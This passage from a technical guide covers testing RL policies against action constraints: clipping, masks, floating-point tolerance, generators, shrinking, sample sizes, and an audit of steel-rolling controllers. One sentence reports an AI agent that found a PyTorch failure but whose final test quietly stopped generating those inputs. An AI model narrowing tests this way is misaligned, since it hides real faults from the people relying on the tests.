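Action logs can be misleading in the same way. In Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.on_policy_algorithm*, the training loop sends a clipped copy of each action to the environment and keeps the original for learning. A log recorded inside the environment therefore contains no out-of-range actions, even when the network outputs them.

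It is safer to copy the limits from the specification into the test as plain numbers than to take them from the environment by asserting `env.action_space.contains(action)`. That assertion can pass actions outside the limits if the environment uses ClipAction, Gymnasium's clipping component. According to Gymnasium's *Action Wrappers*, an environment with this component has declared an action range from minus infinity to infinity since version 1.0.0, because it accepts any number and clips it afterwards. In the documentation's example, a simulated robot receives the action (5, −2, 0) and executes (1, −1, 0). The `contains` test would pass (5, −2, 0).

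The same call can even return clipped actions for one algorithm and raw actions for another. On the forum of RLlib, another training library, imnotpete, in *ARS produces actions outside of `action_space` bounds*, reported that a policy trained with an algorithm called ARS often exceeded its range, while one trained with PPO respected it. A reply explained that the library clipped actions by default for PPO but not for ARS. The PPO policy's good behaviour was therefore no evidence about its network. (The thread concerns version 1.12, which is several years old, so the defaults may have changed.)

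Some environments also correct actions internally. PyTorch publishes a pendulum environment that limits the torque inside its step function before calculating the cost. Others report out-of-range actions. PettingZoo, a library for multi-agent environments, has one component that logs a warning before clipping the action and another that stops with an error. A run without warnings proves little unless the tester knows which design the environment uses. Gymnasium adds a general checker to new environments by default, but it checks the step function only on the first call.

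A test on the executed action is appropriate when the tester wants to know whether a forbidden command can reach the machine, and when the correcting code will be part of the deployed system. It can catch a wrong limit, or noise that another part of the program adds after clipping. But the network exercises the clipping code only when it outputs an out-of-range action, so the tester should also feed extreme actions to that code directly. The developers of OpenAI Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, did this in a test file that appears in Qodo's *Validating Action Space Dimensions and Boundaries in OpenAI Gym*. The test starts two copies of an environment with the same random seed. It gives one copy the maximum action and the other the same action with 100 added to one component, then checks that the resulting observations are identical.

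A test on the raw action is appropriate when the correction might be missing or different in deployment. For example, if a team exports only the network to a robot's computer, the clipping in `predict()` is not included. The raw test also shows how heavily the network depends on correction, which can change with each retraining. Huang and Ontañón's results suggest that a policy trained with a mask will usually fail a pass-or-fail test on the raw action, so recording the violation rate and watching for increases is more useful.

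### The precondition and the assertion

The next step is to write the rule as a precondition on the state and an assertion about the action. The table gives one example of each common kind of constraint, with illustrative numbers. In the table, $g$ is the gap to the car ahead in metres, and $p$ is the valve's previous setting in degrees.

| Constraint | Precondition | Assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed range for acceleration | The state is possible | $-3 \le a \le 2$ |
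| Cap that depends on the gap | The state is possible and $g \ge 0$ | $a \le \min(2,\ g/20)$ |
| Mask $m(s)$ over the robot's three moves | At least one entry of $m(s)$ is 1 | $m_a(s) = 1$ |
| Rate limit on the valve | A previous setting exists and $0 \le p \le 90$ | $\max(0,\ p-5) \le a \le \min(90,\ p+5)$ |

The cap permits an acceleration of 0.5 at a gap of 10 metres and the full 2 at 40 metres or more. The test should calculate the cap separately from the code that enforces it. If both call the same function and that function divides by 10 instead of 20, the test will pass even though the policy accelerates too hard. Existing code can still provide a starting point. *State-dependent action bounds*, by dcbr, implements such limits for a pendulum and a simulated lunar lander, using a Stable-Baselines3 algorithm.

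A mask has the same weakness, since a test that takes its mask from the environment can't detect an error in the mask. For the robot, the tester could independently work out from the distance readings whether forward is permitted. The tester also has to choose whether the precondition refers to the sensor readings or to the obstacle itself. "The sensors register an obstacle" tests the network on the information it receives, while "there is an obstacle" also tests the sensors, so a sensor error might cause a failure.

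For the rate limit, $p$ must be the previous executed action. Suppose the valve stood at 40 degrees, the network proposed 60, and other code reduced this to 45. The next permitted settings run from 40 to 50, but a test that used the proposal of 60 would wrongly require a setting between 55 and 65. The network must also receive $p$, or some other reading of the valve's position, as an input. Otherwise it cannot satisfy the rule, and the test will expose a flaw in the system's design rather than in its training. The first step of an episode has no previous action, so the precondition excludes it unless the specification gives a starting position.

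### Numbers that break the test

Computers round numbers, so a policy can exceed a limit by an amount that has no physical meaning. Neural networks usually calculate with 32-bit numbers, in which 0.1 becomes about 0.1000000015. If the test converts this to Python's more precise format and compares it with 0.1, the assertion fails. A small tolerance prevents this, but it has to suit the scale. Near 2, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.0000002 apart. Near 50, the maximum height reduction in the steel-rolling study, they are about 0.000004 apart, so a tolerance of 0.000001 would be smaller than one rounding step. One millionth of the width of the range is enough in both cases.

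Gymnasium's `contains` function applies no tolerance. It also rejects an array of 64-bit numbers if the environment declares a 32-bit range, even when every value is within the limits. A tester who uses it as the oracle may therefore see failures caused only by the number format.

Units can cause false passes as well as false alarms. Stable-Baselines3's *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks* recommends training with actions scaled to lie between −1 and 1. For the driving policy, a scaled action $u$ then corresponds to an acceleration of

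$$a = 2.5u - 0.5$$

A scaled action of 1.3 means an acceleration of 2.75, which is above the limit of 2. A test that compares 1.3 directly with the limits of −3 and 2 wrongly passes. Gymnasium's RescaleAction component doesn't remove the excess, because it applies a linear formula without clipping.

The opposite mistake appears in the RLlib forum thread *Eval agent computes action outside of Environment Bounds*. Thomas_Langerak's policy had two actions that should each lie between 0 and 1, but the evaluation returned values outside that range. A reply attributed such cases to a known bug in which the library failed to convert the network's scaled output. A scaled output of −0.5 would look like a violation, although it represents a permitted action of 0.25.

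Many policies receive observations that other code has scaled, often by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The generator and the precondition should use metres and degrees, and the test harness should then apply the scaling from training before it calls the network. Otherwise, a gap of 80 metres reaches the network as the number 80, which represents a gap 80 standard deviations above the mean, and the result is weak evidence of how the policy drives.

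A range assertion must be worded so that it fails when the action is NaN ("not a number"). Any ordering comparison with NaN is false, so `assert a <= 2` fails on NaN, but `assert not a > 2` passes, and a loop that counts violations using `a > 2` misses it. Hand-written clipping can also hide the problem. In Python, `min(2.0, max(-3.0, a))` turns NaN into −3, so an invalid output becomes hard braking that passes every range test. A separate assertion that the raw action is a finite number catches this.

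Finally, some states have no permitted action. If a fault leaves the valve at 97 degrees, the rate limit permits 92 to 102 and the fixed range permits 0 to 90, so no setting satisfies both. A mask can also forbid every action. If a program then replaces every score with −100,000,000, softmax gives all the forbidden actions the same probability, and the policy picks one at random without raising an error. The preconditions in the table exclude these states because no policy could pass in them. Someone still has to decide what the system should do in these states, such as hold the valve still or shut down, and a second test should check that it does so.

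### When the environment doesn't enforce the rule

A test that waits for the environment to object to a forbidden action needs an environment that checks for one. pyRDDLGym, a simulator for planning problems, makes this check optional. Its problems come in a language called RDDL, in which an author can write preconditions that every action must satisfy. The documentation uses a building with two elevators as an example. In each elevator, the controller can open the door, close the door or move the car, and the precondition for every elevator $e$ is

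$$\text{open}(e) + \text{close}(e) + \text{move}(e) \le 1$$

where each term is 1 if the controller gives that command and 0 otherwise.

The documentation includes an example in which a controller acts at random with `enforce_action_constraints=True`. The controller soon commands the first elevator to open and close its door in the same step. The simulator then stops with an error that shows the action and the broken rule, which gives the tester a counterexample.

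The source code in the error message shows that the simulator checks preconditions only when this setting is on. With the setting off, the simulator would calculate the next state and reward from the contradictory command without checking it. The episode would continue, and its return would look like any other. A tester who counted errors would find none, however often the controller broke the rule.

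A mask with one entry per command wouldn't prevent this violation, because opening and closing are each permitted on their own. The rule forbids combining them, so the assertion has to check the whole action.

To measure a violation rate, the tester can leave the setting off and call the simulator's `check_action_preconditions` function before each step. With the option `silent=True`, the function returns true or false instead of stopping the run. It takes an action but no state, so it checks the action against the simulator's current state. If a generator produces the states, the test harness must load each one into the simulator before calling the function.

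The documentation also shows how to avoid forbidden actions by redrawing until the simulator accepts an action. The first draw is the raw action and the accepted draw is the executed action, so a test of the network should record the first draw. The loop stops only when an action is accepted, so it would run forever in a state with no permitted action. It would also run forever if the policy always takes its most likely action and that action is forbidden, because every draw would be the same.

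This example demonstrates the simulator with a random controller, so it provides no evidence about how often trained policies break such rules. The same check would work for neural policies. In *Vejde*, Nyberg and Johnson (2025) trained such policies on eight problem domains written in RDDL.

### The most likely action and a sampled action

The right assertion for a stochastic policy depends on how the policy will run. If the deployed system always takes the most likely action, the test can do the same and require every action to pass. In Stable-Baselines3, `predict()` samples from a stochastic policy by default, and the caller has to set `deterministic=True` to get the most likely action. The library's guide suggests trying this setting during evaluation because it often improves performance, so a team could easily use it in tests but not in deployment.

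If the deployed system samples, the assertion should limit the probability of a forbidden action in each state:

$$\Pr(a \text{ is forbidden} \mid s) \le \delta$$

The tester chooses $\delta$, and should make it smaller the more often the policy acts.

In many cases the test can calculate this probability without drawing any actions. For discrete actions, it adds up the softmax probabilities of the forbidden ones. For a Gaussian with a permitted range from $l$ to $h$, the probability is

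$$\Phi\left(\frac{l-\mu}{\sigma}\right) + 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a Gaussian with mean 0 and spread 1 falls below $x$. Suppose the driving policy has a mean of 1.4 and a spread of 0.3. About 2.3% of its samples exceed the limit of 2, so the test fails at $\delta = 0.001$. To pass with the same spread, the mean would have to be about 1.07 or lower. No Gaussian can pass with $\delta = 0$.

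Calculating the probability also makes the test repeatable. If the test draws one action per state, the same state can fail on one run and pass on the next, which makes it hard to shrink a counterexample. For some constraints, such as the limit on the total power of HalfCheetah's six joints, the probability has no convenient formula, so the tester must estimate it from repeated draws. The number of draws determines how small a probability the test can detect.

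### Comparing two runs of the same policy

All the properties so far examine one action at a time, so a policy can satisfy them and still respond to a change in state in the wrong direction. Suppose that at the same speed, the driving policy accelerates at 0.2 when the gap is 30 metres and at 1.0 when it is 20 metres. The cap is 1.5 in the first state and 1.0 in the second, so both actions pass, even though the policy accelerates harder when the car ahead is closer.

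A relational property catches this by running the policy on two related states and comparing the actions. For any speed $v$ and two gaps $g_1$ and $g_2$,

$$g_1 \le g_2 \ \Rightarrow\ f(v, g_1) \le f(v, g_2) + \epsilon$$

where $f$ is the policy and $\epsilon$ is the rounding tolerance. In words, a worse reading must not produce a weaker response. The generator draws one speed and two gaps, and the tester doesn't need to know the correct acceleration for either. With discrete actions, the test can compare probabilities instead, for example by requiring that a closer obstacle never makes braking less likely. Formal verification can also prove some relational properties for every pair of states in a region.

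The two runs should differ only in the reading under test. If the policy samples its actions, random noise could reverse their order, so the test should compare the means. Clipping can also change the result. Raw actions of −5 at 20 metres and −7 at 30 metres are in the wrong order, so the relational test fails on them, but both become −3 after clipping, so it passes on the executed actions. The car brakes as hard as it can in both runs, so the failure here indicates a possible problem with the network but no danger on the road.

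The tester must also be sure that the rule is true. A heater controller should usually supply more power as a room gets colder, but an indoor reading of −60 degrees probably means a broken sensor, and switching off may be the better response. The precondition must exclude such readings, or the test will report good behaviour as a failure.

### Ruling out a policy that does nothing

A driving policy that outputs zero in every state passes the fixed range, the cap and the relational property. An elevator controller that never gives a command also satisfies its precondition, because $0 \le 1$. Training can produce policies close to these, as it did with the penalties on Huang and Ontañón's larger maps.

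A progress property requires the policy to act when the situation clearly calls for it. For the driving policy, the precondition could be that the car is stationary with a gap of at least 50 metres, and the assertion could be that the acceleration is at least 0.5. For the elevators, the property could be that a controller with a passenger waiting gives at least one command. These versions check a single action, so they need no simulation.

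A policy can pass a test that checks each action separately and still make no progress. For example, an elevator policy that alternates between opening and closing the door issues a command at every step, but the elevator never moves. To catch this, the test has to run the environment and require a result within a time limit, such as reaching the passenger's floor within 50 steps. This test is slower, and it may fail because of the environment rather than the policy, for example if another passenger kept the elevator busy.

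Progress properties are harder to get right than limits, because a specification usually gives the maximum acceleration but rarely the minimum that counts as progress. That minimum should be low enough that any acceptable policy would meet it. Progress properties are also easy to leave out. For instance, a catalogue of 11 specifications for steel-rolling controllers failed to catch a stall.

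## Choosing test states and the number of runs

A property applies to every state that meets its precondition, but a test checks only the states its generator produces. The source of those states determines which faults the test can find, and the number of states determines how rare a fault the test is likely to catch.

Suppose that the driving policy receives three inputs: the car's speed (0 to 30 metres per second), the gap to the car ahead (0 to 100 metres) and the speed of the car ahead (0 to 30 metres per second). It exceeds its acceleration limit only when each input lies in the top tenth of its range, so both cars are travelling faster than 27 metres per second with more than 90 metres between them. A generator that draws each input uniformly and independently lands in this region with probability

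$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

The fault therefore occupies 0.1% of the volume of the input space. Each draw misses it with probability 0.999, so 200 draws all miss it with probability $0.999^{200}$, or about 82%. Even 2,995 draws all miss it 5% of the time. A single test with all three inputs at their maximum finds it.

### Uniform draws and hand-chosen states

With uniform draws, the tester can find any fault that takes up a reasonable share of the input space without assuming where the policy goes wrong. Uniform draws work less well as a fault depends on more inputs. If the policy erred only when six inputs were all in the top tenth of their ranges, the faulty region would be a millionth of the input space, and the tester would need about 3 million draws to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%.

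Hand-chosen states work when the tester can guess where a fault is. Good candidates are the minimum and maximum of each input, zero, and values on either side of a threshold in the rule, such as gaps just below and just above 40 metres for the cap in the previous section. If the driving policy's fault lay between 80% and 90% of each range instead, uniform draws would find it as often as before, because the region would be the same size, but tests of all eight combinations of minimum and maximum would miss it. The number of combinations doubles with every input, from 8 for three inputs to 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty.

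Both methods can produce impossible states when inputs depend on one another. Many policies receive recent readings as well as current ones. If the driving policy also receives the gap from a tenth of a second earlier, the two gaps can differ by at most 3 metres, because neither car travels faster than 30 metres per second. If a generator draws both gaps independently from 0 to 100 metres, only about 6% of the pairs are possible. A hand-written test that sets the earlier gap to its maximum and the current gap to zero also describes an impossible state, although each value is possible on its own.

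### Recorded states

Taking test states from a log of the states a policy visits avoids most impossible states, because the environment has already made the inputs consistent. Those that remain come mainly from logging mistakes, such as storing each state with the next step's action mask. The log also contains states in proportion to how often the policy visits them, so it is good for finding faults in common situations.

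Recorded states cover only situations that the policy encountered. A log of city driving would contain no speeds above 27 metres per second, so it would never expose the fault in the example, however long it was. In a log of motorway driving, a fifth of the states might be in the faulty region. Long logs can also be less varied than they look. At ten steps per second, 10,000 recorded states cover less than 17 minutes of driving, and neighbouring states are nearly identical. Taking a few states from each of many episodes gives more variety.

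Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, measured how many failures can be missed by testing a policy only from its own states. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on each of four simulated robots, then started every agent from states that other agents had reached. To find states from which a good policy could continue, they recorded 200 episodes per agent, kept the 100 with the highest returns, and took five states from each. An agent failed if the simulator ended the episode early, for example because the robot fell over. The table gives average failure rates for two of the algorithms, both for agents continuing from their own states and for agents taking over from others trained with the same algorithm.

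| Robot | PPO, own states | PPO, others' states | SAC, own states | SAC, others' states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9% | 81.6% | 0.9% | 38.0% |
| Walker2d | 0.0% | 70.1% | 0.8% | 26.9% |
| Hopper | 0.9% | 56.5% | 0.4% | 32.6% |
| Ant | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% |

Lan and colleagues plotted the states of six Humanoid agents trained on the same task with different random seeds and found almost no overlap. Each agent had learned to balance in its own posture, so an agent taking over from another first had to correct the posture it inherited. The four-legged Ant is much harder to tip over, which probably explains its low failure rates.

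These results are several years old and cover falls rather than forbidden actions, but they show that a policy can do well in nearly all the states it reaches itself and badly in other possible states. *Breaking Habits* (2025) describes a related problem, in which agents learn shortcuts that work only along their usual paths. Logs from several independently trained policies are a useful source of states that are possible but unfamiliar to the policy being tested.

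### Perturbed recordings

Another way testers can leave the usual path is to change recorded states slightly. If a motorway log contains a gap of 88 metres at 28 metres per second, adding 3 metres to the gap could reveal the fault in the example. Small changes find faults close to the recorded states, but rarely ones that need several large changes at once. They also tend to break relationships between inputs. If a tester changes a distance reading but not the camera image, the network receives inputs that no longer match.

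Keeping each value within its range doesn't guarantee that a state is valid. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, a genetic search started from ordinary game states and changed each field with a probability of 10%, using changes designed to stay within the field's valid bounds. A fuzzer also mutated states. A state counted as solvable if at least one of a set of strong neural policies survived the first ten steps from it. About 40% to 90% of the candidate states passed this check, depending on the game and the method. The paper suggests that many of the others are probably unsolvable and therefore invalid.

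Tests of survival should use solvable states, but this requirement is too strict for tests of action constraints. A state from which every policy soon loses may still be reachable and have a permitted action. A valid test state for a rule about a single action only has to be possible and leave the policy at least one way to comply.

### Generated episodes

A tester can also generate only the starting state and let the policy run from there, checking the raw action at every step. The simulator calculates all the later states, so they are consistent with one another and with the policy's behaviour. This method finds faults that appear only after a particular sequence of actions, such as a valve setting that drifts towards its limit over 50 steps. It can miss faults in states that the policy avoids, and each starting state may require hundreds of simulator steps instead of one call to the network.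 An impossible starting state can also make all the later states impossible.

Most environments' interfaces don't let a tester define the initial conditions, as Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) note in *Gimitest*. Their open-source tool wraps an environment's reset and step functions so that the tester's own code runs whenever the program calls them. In their example of an agent that lands a spacecraft, this code picks a random altitude and amount of fuel at each reset.

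The same tool can add noise to the agent's observations, for instance by making the altitude reading too high. The spacecraft's real state is still possible and only the observation is wrong, so this is a fair test of how the policy handles a faulty sensor. If the rule depends on the real altitude, the tester has to keep that value for the oracle.

### Keeping the inputs consistent

A mask is especially easy to mismatch with its state. For the robot that can move forward, left or right, a generator might draw three distances and, separately, three random yes-or-no entries for the mask. Only one of the eight possible masks is correct for those distances, so on average seven out of eight tests use a wrong mask. If the mask wrongly permits forward, the robot may drive at a wall, which is a false alarm because the real mask would have ruled that move out. If it wrongly forbids forward, the test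 can pass without checking what the policy would do in an open corridor.

The remedy is to draw the independent inputs and calculate the rest from them:

```python
@st.composite
def robot_states(draw):
    front = draw(st.floats(0, 5))
    left = draw(st.floats(0, 5))
    right = draw(st.floats(0, 5))
    mask = deployed_mask(front, left, right)
    return (front, left, right), mask
```

Here `deployed_mask` is the code that produces the mask in the real system, so the policy receives the same mask in testing as in use. As before, the oracle should make its own check instead of calling this function. For the driving policy, the generator could draw the current gap and the two speeds, then calculate the earlier gap from them.

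Naziri and colleagues found the same need in ordinary software. Hypothesis's built-in strategies draw each value independently, so a rule that relates one input to another usually requires a custom generator. One of their examples is a function that averages numbers over groups of devices, where every device must belong to exactly one group. A random list of groups rarely satisfies this rule. The custom generator instead draws one group label for each device and puts devices with the same label together, so the groups always satisfy the rule.

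Discarding impossible states with `assume` is simpler, but it wastes most draws when possible states are rare, as with the two gaps. It can also hide errors in the code that decides what to discard. One database test in the study by Naziri and colleagues discarded every query that the server rejected, so it could never detect a server that wrongly rejected a valid query. Similarly, a policy test that discards every state in which the mask forbids all actions cannot detect a mask that forbids too much.

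Testers can also narrow a generator too far after a false alarm. An AI agent in the study reported that a PyTorch function failed when called with no dimensions to rearrange, but the agent's final test no longer generated such calls. Briefly recording each excluded group of states and the reason for excluding it makes this easier to spot.

### When shrinking produces impossible states

A generator that produces only possible states doesn't guarantee a possible counterexample, because shrinking changes the state afterwards. According to Hypothesis' *Integrated vs type based shrinking*, Haskell's QuickCheck shrinks a value based on its type, not on the generator that produced it. Such a method treats the driving policy's two gaps as unrelated numbers. If the policy fails with an earlier gap of 82 metres and a current gap of 81, the shrinker may replace the earlier gap with 0. If the policy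 still fails, the report shows a gap that grew by 81 metres in a tenth of a second. An engineer could waste hours investigating this impossible state, even though the original failure was real.

As Xia (2018) explains in *Hedgehog*, a mailing-list post about another testing library, QuickCheck users must therefore remember to make both the generator and the shrinker satisfy the precondition. Hypothesis avoids this problem by simplifying the sequence of random choices that the generator made and running the generator again, a method that MacIver and Donaldson (2020) describe in *Test-case reduction via test-case generation*. When the new run produces a smaller current gap, the generator recalculates the earlier gap to match.

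Hypothesis warns that this protection breaks if the generated data depends on global state outside the generator. For example, if a generator reads states from a simulator that keeps running between draws, the same choices would produce a different state on the second run. The shrinker could then lose the failure or report a mix of data from two points in the simulation.

Shrinking also exposes ranges that are too wide. It still follows the generator's rules, but it produces simple values much more often than random sampling does. If the generator allows gaps from 0 to 100 metres, uniform draws put the cars within 10 centimetres of each other about once in a thousand tests, while shrinking moves the gap directly toward 0. A lower limit that seemed harmless can therefore appear in the final report. The tester should set the lower limit to the smallest gap that can really occur.

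Regenerating the state doesn't necessarily simplify it faster or better. *Evaluating shrinking* compared three Haskell frameworks and found that QuickCheck's method was usually faster and that its final counterexamples were competitive.

### How many runs a test needs

The calculation for the 0.1% fault works for any violation rate. If a policy violates a property with probability $p$ on each independent draw, it passes $k$ draws with probability $(1-p)^k$. To keep that below a chosen error probability $\epsilon$, the tester uses the smallest whole number $k$ for which

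$$(1-p)^k < \epsilon, \quad \text{so} \quad k > \frac{\ln \epsilon}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Violation rate to detect | Runs for a 5% chance of missing it | 1% chance | 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 66 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |

For a 5% chance of missing the fault, the number of runs $k$ is roughly 3 divided by the violation rate, so a fault ten times rarer needs about ten times as many runs. Reducing the chance of missing a fault from 5% to 0.1% takes only 2.3 times as many.

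The formula also applies to a policy that samples its action in one fixed state. If the policy chooses a forbidden action there with probability 0.001, detecting it would take 2,995 samples, or nearly 300,000 for a hundred such states. The test can avoid this sampling where the formulas in the previous section apply.

The draws must be independent and come from one stated distribution. Hypothesis generates simple and extreme values more often to find bugs, so it isn't designed for this kind of sampling. A tester who wants a violation rate should draw the states with an ordinary random-number generator and use Hypothesis to find and simplify counterexamples. The test suite should also include hand-chosen states, but the count $k$ should exclude them.

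### Repeated runs on Gymnasium agents

*ProbTest* automates this calculation for programs with random outcomes. The tester supplies a program with a fixed input, an assertion, the highest acceptable violation probability $p$, and $\epsilon$. The tool tries $k = 2, 3, 4$ and so on until it finds the required number of runs. It then runs the program up to $k$ times, reporting a failure and stopping at the first violation, or reporting a pass if there is none.

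The tool derives $k$ from the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to see every kind of item at least once. Here there are two kinds, a run that satisfies the assertion and a run that violates it. The probability of not having seen both after $k$ runs is

$$(1-p)^k + p^k$$

The second term is the chance that every run violates the assertion. For small $p$, this chance is negligible, so the result matches the simpler formula. The tool repeats one input, while a property-based test draws a new state for each run. The arithmetic is the same if drawing the state counts as part of the run.

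The reinforcement-learning experiments used two Gymnasium environments. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a slippery grid with holes and moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time. In Cliff Walking, the agent must avoid the edge of a cliff. The agents learned with Q-learning, using a table of action values instead of a neural network. The properties concerned episode outcomes, such as never falling into a hole, rather than limits on actions.

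With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the tool used 299 runs to test for falling into a hole, where the acceptable probability was 0.01, and 2,995 runs to test the other properties, where it was 0.001. The experimenters estimated each agent's true violation rate from 100,000 runs and repeated the whole test 100 times to see how often it found a violation.

| Environment and property | Training episodes | Estimated violation rate | Share of tests that found a violation |
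|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake 4×4, no fall within 100 steps | 100 | 0.0% | 0% |
| Frozen Lake 4×4, episode ends within 100 steps | 100 | 0.2% | 99% |
| Frozen Lake 7×7, no fall within 200 steps | 25,000 | 0.0% | 0% |
| Frozen Lake 7×7, episode ends within 200 steps | 25,000 | 6.0% | 100% |
| Cliff Walking, no fall within 30 steps | 25,000 | 0.7% | 100% |

At every training length where the estimated violation rate was at or above the acceptable rate, the test found a violation in at least 99 of 100 repetitions. This is better than the guaranteed 95%, mainly because most of the true rates were well above the acceptable rate. At a rate of 0.2%, for example, the formula gives 2,995 runs a 99.7% chance of finding a violation. The formula treats the agent as a black box, so it should work equally well for neural policies, but the violation rates measured here can't be used to estimate theirs.

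More training didn't improve every property. On the 4×4 lake, falls became rarer with each increase in training, but the share of episodes that ran past 100 steps rose sharply at first.

| Training episodes | Falls into a hole | Runs past 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.0% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 11.9% | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1.6% | 71.5% |
| 40 | 0.0% | 22.6% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Falling into a hole ends the episode, so an agent that falls quickly satisfies the time limit. After 30 episodes of training, the agent had probably learned to avoid the holes but not yet to reach the goal, so it wandered until time ran out. A tester who checked only for falls would have seen steady improvement. On the 7×7 lake, the rate of falls dropped from 5.5% after 10,000 training episodes to 0.0% after 20,000, but the rate of overlong episodes stayed between 5% and 8% even after 25,000. In Cliff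 Walking, the agent's violation rate was 0.7% after both 15,000 and 25,000 training episodes.

### What a pass means

If a policy has a violation rate of $p$ or more, the chance that it passes all $k$ runs is less than $\epsilon$. *ProbTest* wrongly describes $k$ passing runs as a guarantee that the property holds with probability $1-\epsilon$. The chance that a policy is safe, given that it passed, also depends on how common bad policies were before the test.

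Suppose a team trains 1,000 policies, of which 900 have a violation rate of 1% and 100 have no violations. The team tests each policy with 299 runs. About 5% of the bad policies, or 45, pass by luck, along with all 100 good ones. About 31% of the policies that passed are therefore bad, although $\epsilon$ was 5%. If only 100 of the 1,000 policies had been bad, the share would have been about 0.5%.

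A failure can also be misleading when the specification allows some violations. A policy with a violation rate of 0.5% meets a requirement of at most 1%, but it has a 78% chance of at least one violation in 299 runs, which the tool would report as a failure. To pass 95% of the time, a policy would need a violation rate of about 0.017%, nearly sixty times lower than the requirement. The rule suits constraints that the policy should never break. When some violations are allowed, the tester should complete all the runs, count the violations and estimate the rate.

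When a test has already run without a failure, the same formula gives an upper bound on the violation rate. For 200 random draws, the bound $u$ satisfies

$$(1-u)^{200} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad u = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 0.015$$

If the true failure rate were 1.5% or higher, 200 passes in a row would happen at most 5% of the time, so 1.5% is a 95% upper confidence bound on that rate. For the 100 examples that Hypothesis runs by default, the bound would be about 3% if the draws were independent and random. For 10,000 draws, it is 0.03%.

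The bound holds only for the distribution the test states were drawn from. The driving policy with the 0.1% fault passes 200 uniform draws 82% of the time. When it passes, the bound of 1.5% is correct, because the policy's violation rate under uniform draws is only 0.1%. But on a motorway where a fifth of the states lie in the faulty region, the same policy would break its limit in 20% of steps.

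A low rate per step can also add up over an episode. At a rate of 0.001 per step, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 independent steps is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

A controller that acts ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes, so a per-step violation rate that sounds small can mean a violation in most two-minute runs.

Real steps are rarely independent, because a policy that breaks its limit in one state often does so again in the next. Suppose a policy averages one violation per 1,000 steps. If the violations came in runs of ten, only about 10% of 1,000-step episodes would contain any, but if the policy broke the rule exactly once per episode, for example when setting off, every episode would contain one. A tester who cares about whole episodes should therefore count each episode as one run and record whether it contained any violation. The 95% upper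 bound on the proportion of episodes with a violation then falls below 1% after 299 independent episodes without one.

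## An audit of 174 steel-rolling controllers

Siboni and colleagues combined random test states, hand-chosen edge cases and mathematical proofs in an audit of 174 controllers for their steel-rolling mill. The controllers are short Python programs written by a language model, not neural networks, and they state that their formal audit does not apply to neural policies. Most of the formal audit relies on reading the controller's source code, which wouldn't help with a network because its behaviour depends on thousands of trained weights. The randomized tests would transfer to a network, because they only need to supply a state and read the action. Most of the rules would also transfer, since they describe actions and not code. The failure rates would not, because a program with a handful of if-statements can fail in different states from a network.

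### The permitted reductions

Before each pass, the controller receives ten numbers: the current and target values of the slab's thickness, grain size and temperature, the rolling force and torque, the mill's limit on height reduction, and the number of passes so far. One of its three outputs is the height reduction, which has 501 possible levels from 0 to 50 mm in steps of 0.1 mm.

The mask permits a reduction $r$ when

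$$r \le \min(L,\ 0.7h,\ h - h^*)$$

where $L$ is the mill's limit, $h$ is the current thickness and $h^*$ is the target thickness. Suppose the slab is 12 mm thick, the target is 10 mm and the mill's limit is 30 mm. The three terms are 30, 8.4 and 2, so the controller may remove at most 2 mm. That leaves 21 of the 501 levels, from 0 to 2.0 mm. At the start of the same job, with a slab of 100 mm, the mill's limit is the smallest term and 301 levels are permitted. The 70% term matters when the target is thin compared with the slab. A 20 mm slab with a target of 5 mm may lose 14 mm in one pass, not 15.

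The simulator treats any reduction below 1 mm as an empty pass. The slab isn't rolled, but the pass still counts towards the maximum of 25 per episode.

### Five layers of checks

The first layer checks the source code, without running it, for forbidden imports, possible divisions by zero, and controllers that never read the mask. The second, interval analysis, tracks the possible range of each input through the program's arithmetic. If the thickness lies between 5 and 110 mm and the target between 5 and 15 mm, the amount left to remove lies between −10 and 105 mm. The negative values never occur in practice, because the slab never starts below its target, but the analysis includes them because it treats the two inputs as independent. It can therefore warn about outputs that no real slab would produce.

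The third layer is a catalogue of 11 specifications. An "error" marks a rule whose violation could damage equipment or spoil the steel.

| Category | Specification | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The reduction never takes the slab below its target thickness | Error |
| Safety | The reduction never exceeds the mill's limit | Error |
| Safety | The reduction is never negative | Error |
| Monotonicity | A thicker slab gets a larger reduction | Warning |
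| Monotonicity | A smaller grain size gets a longer wait | Information |
| Monotonicity | A higher rolling force gets a lower speed | Information |
| Responsiveness | The reduction varies with thickness | Warning |
| Responsiveness | The wait varies with temperature or grain size | Warning |
| Responsiveness | The speed varies with force or temperature | Information |
| Consistency | The same input always gives the same output | Error |
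| Consistency | A small change in the input causes no sudden jump in the output | Warning |

Unlike the other rules, the three responsiveness rules require only that some pair of inputs produces different outputs, so one such pair proves that the controller satisfies the rule. A test that finds no such pair doesn't prove a violation, because it may have tried the wrong inputs. These rules catch programs that return a constant, but they would reveal little about a neural policy, whose output nearly always varies at least slightly with its input.

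In the fourth layer, a translator turns the controller's code into logical formulas for Z3, a program that can decide whether a set of formulas has a solution. To prove a rule, the audit uses Z3 to search for a valid input that breaks it. If none exists, the rule holds everywhere in the stated ranges. For a monotonicity rule, the audit translates the controller twice, requires both copies to have the same inputs except for one, and uses Z3 to check whether the outputs can be in the wrong order.

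Z3 cannot handle every controller, because the translator doesn't support some operations from NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical arrays. If the audit can't translate a rule, it sends the rule to the fifth layer, which runs the controller on test inputs.

### The randomized tests

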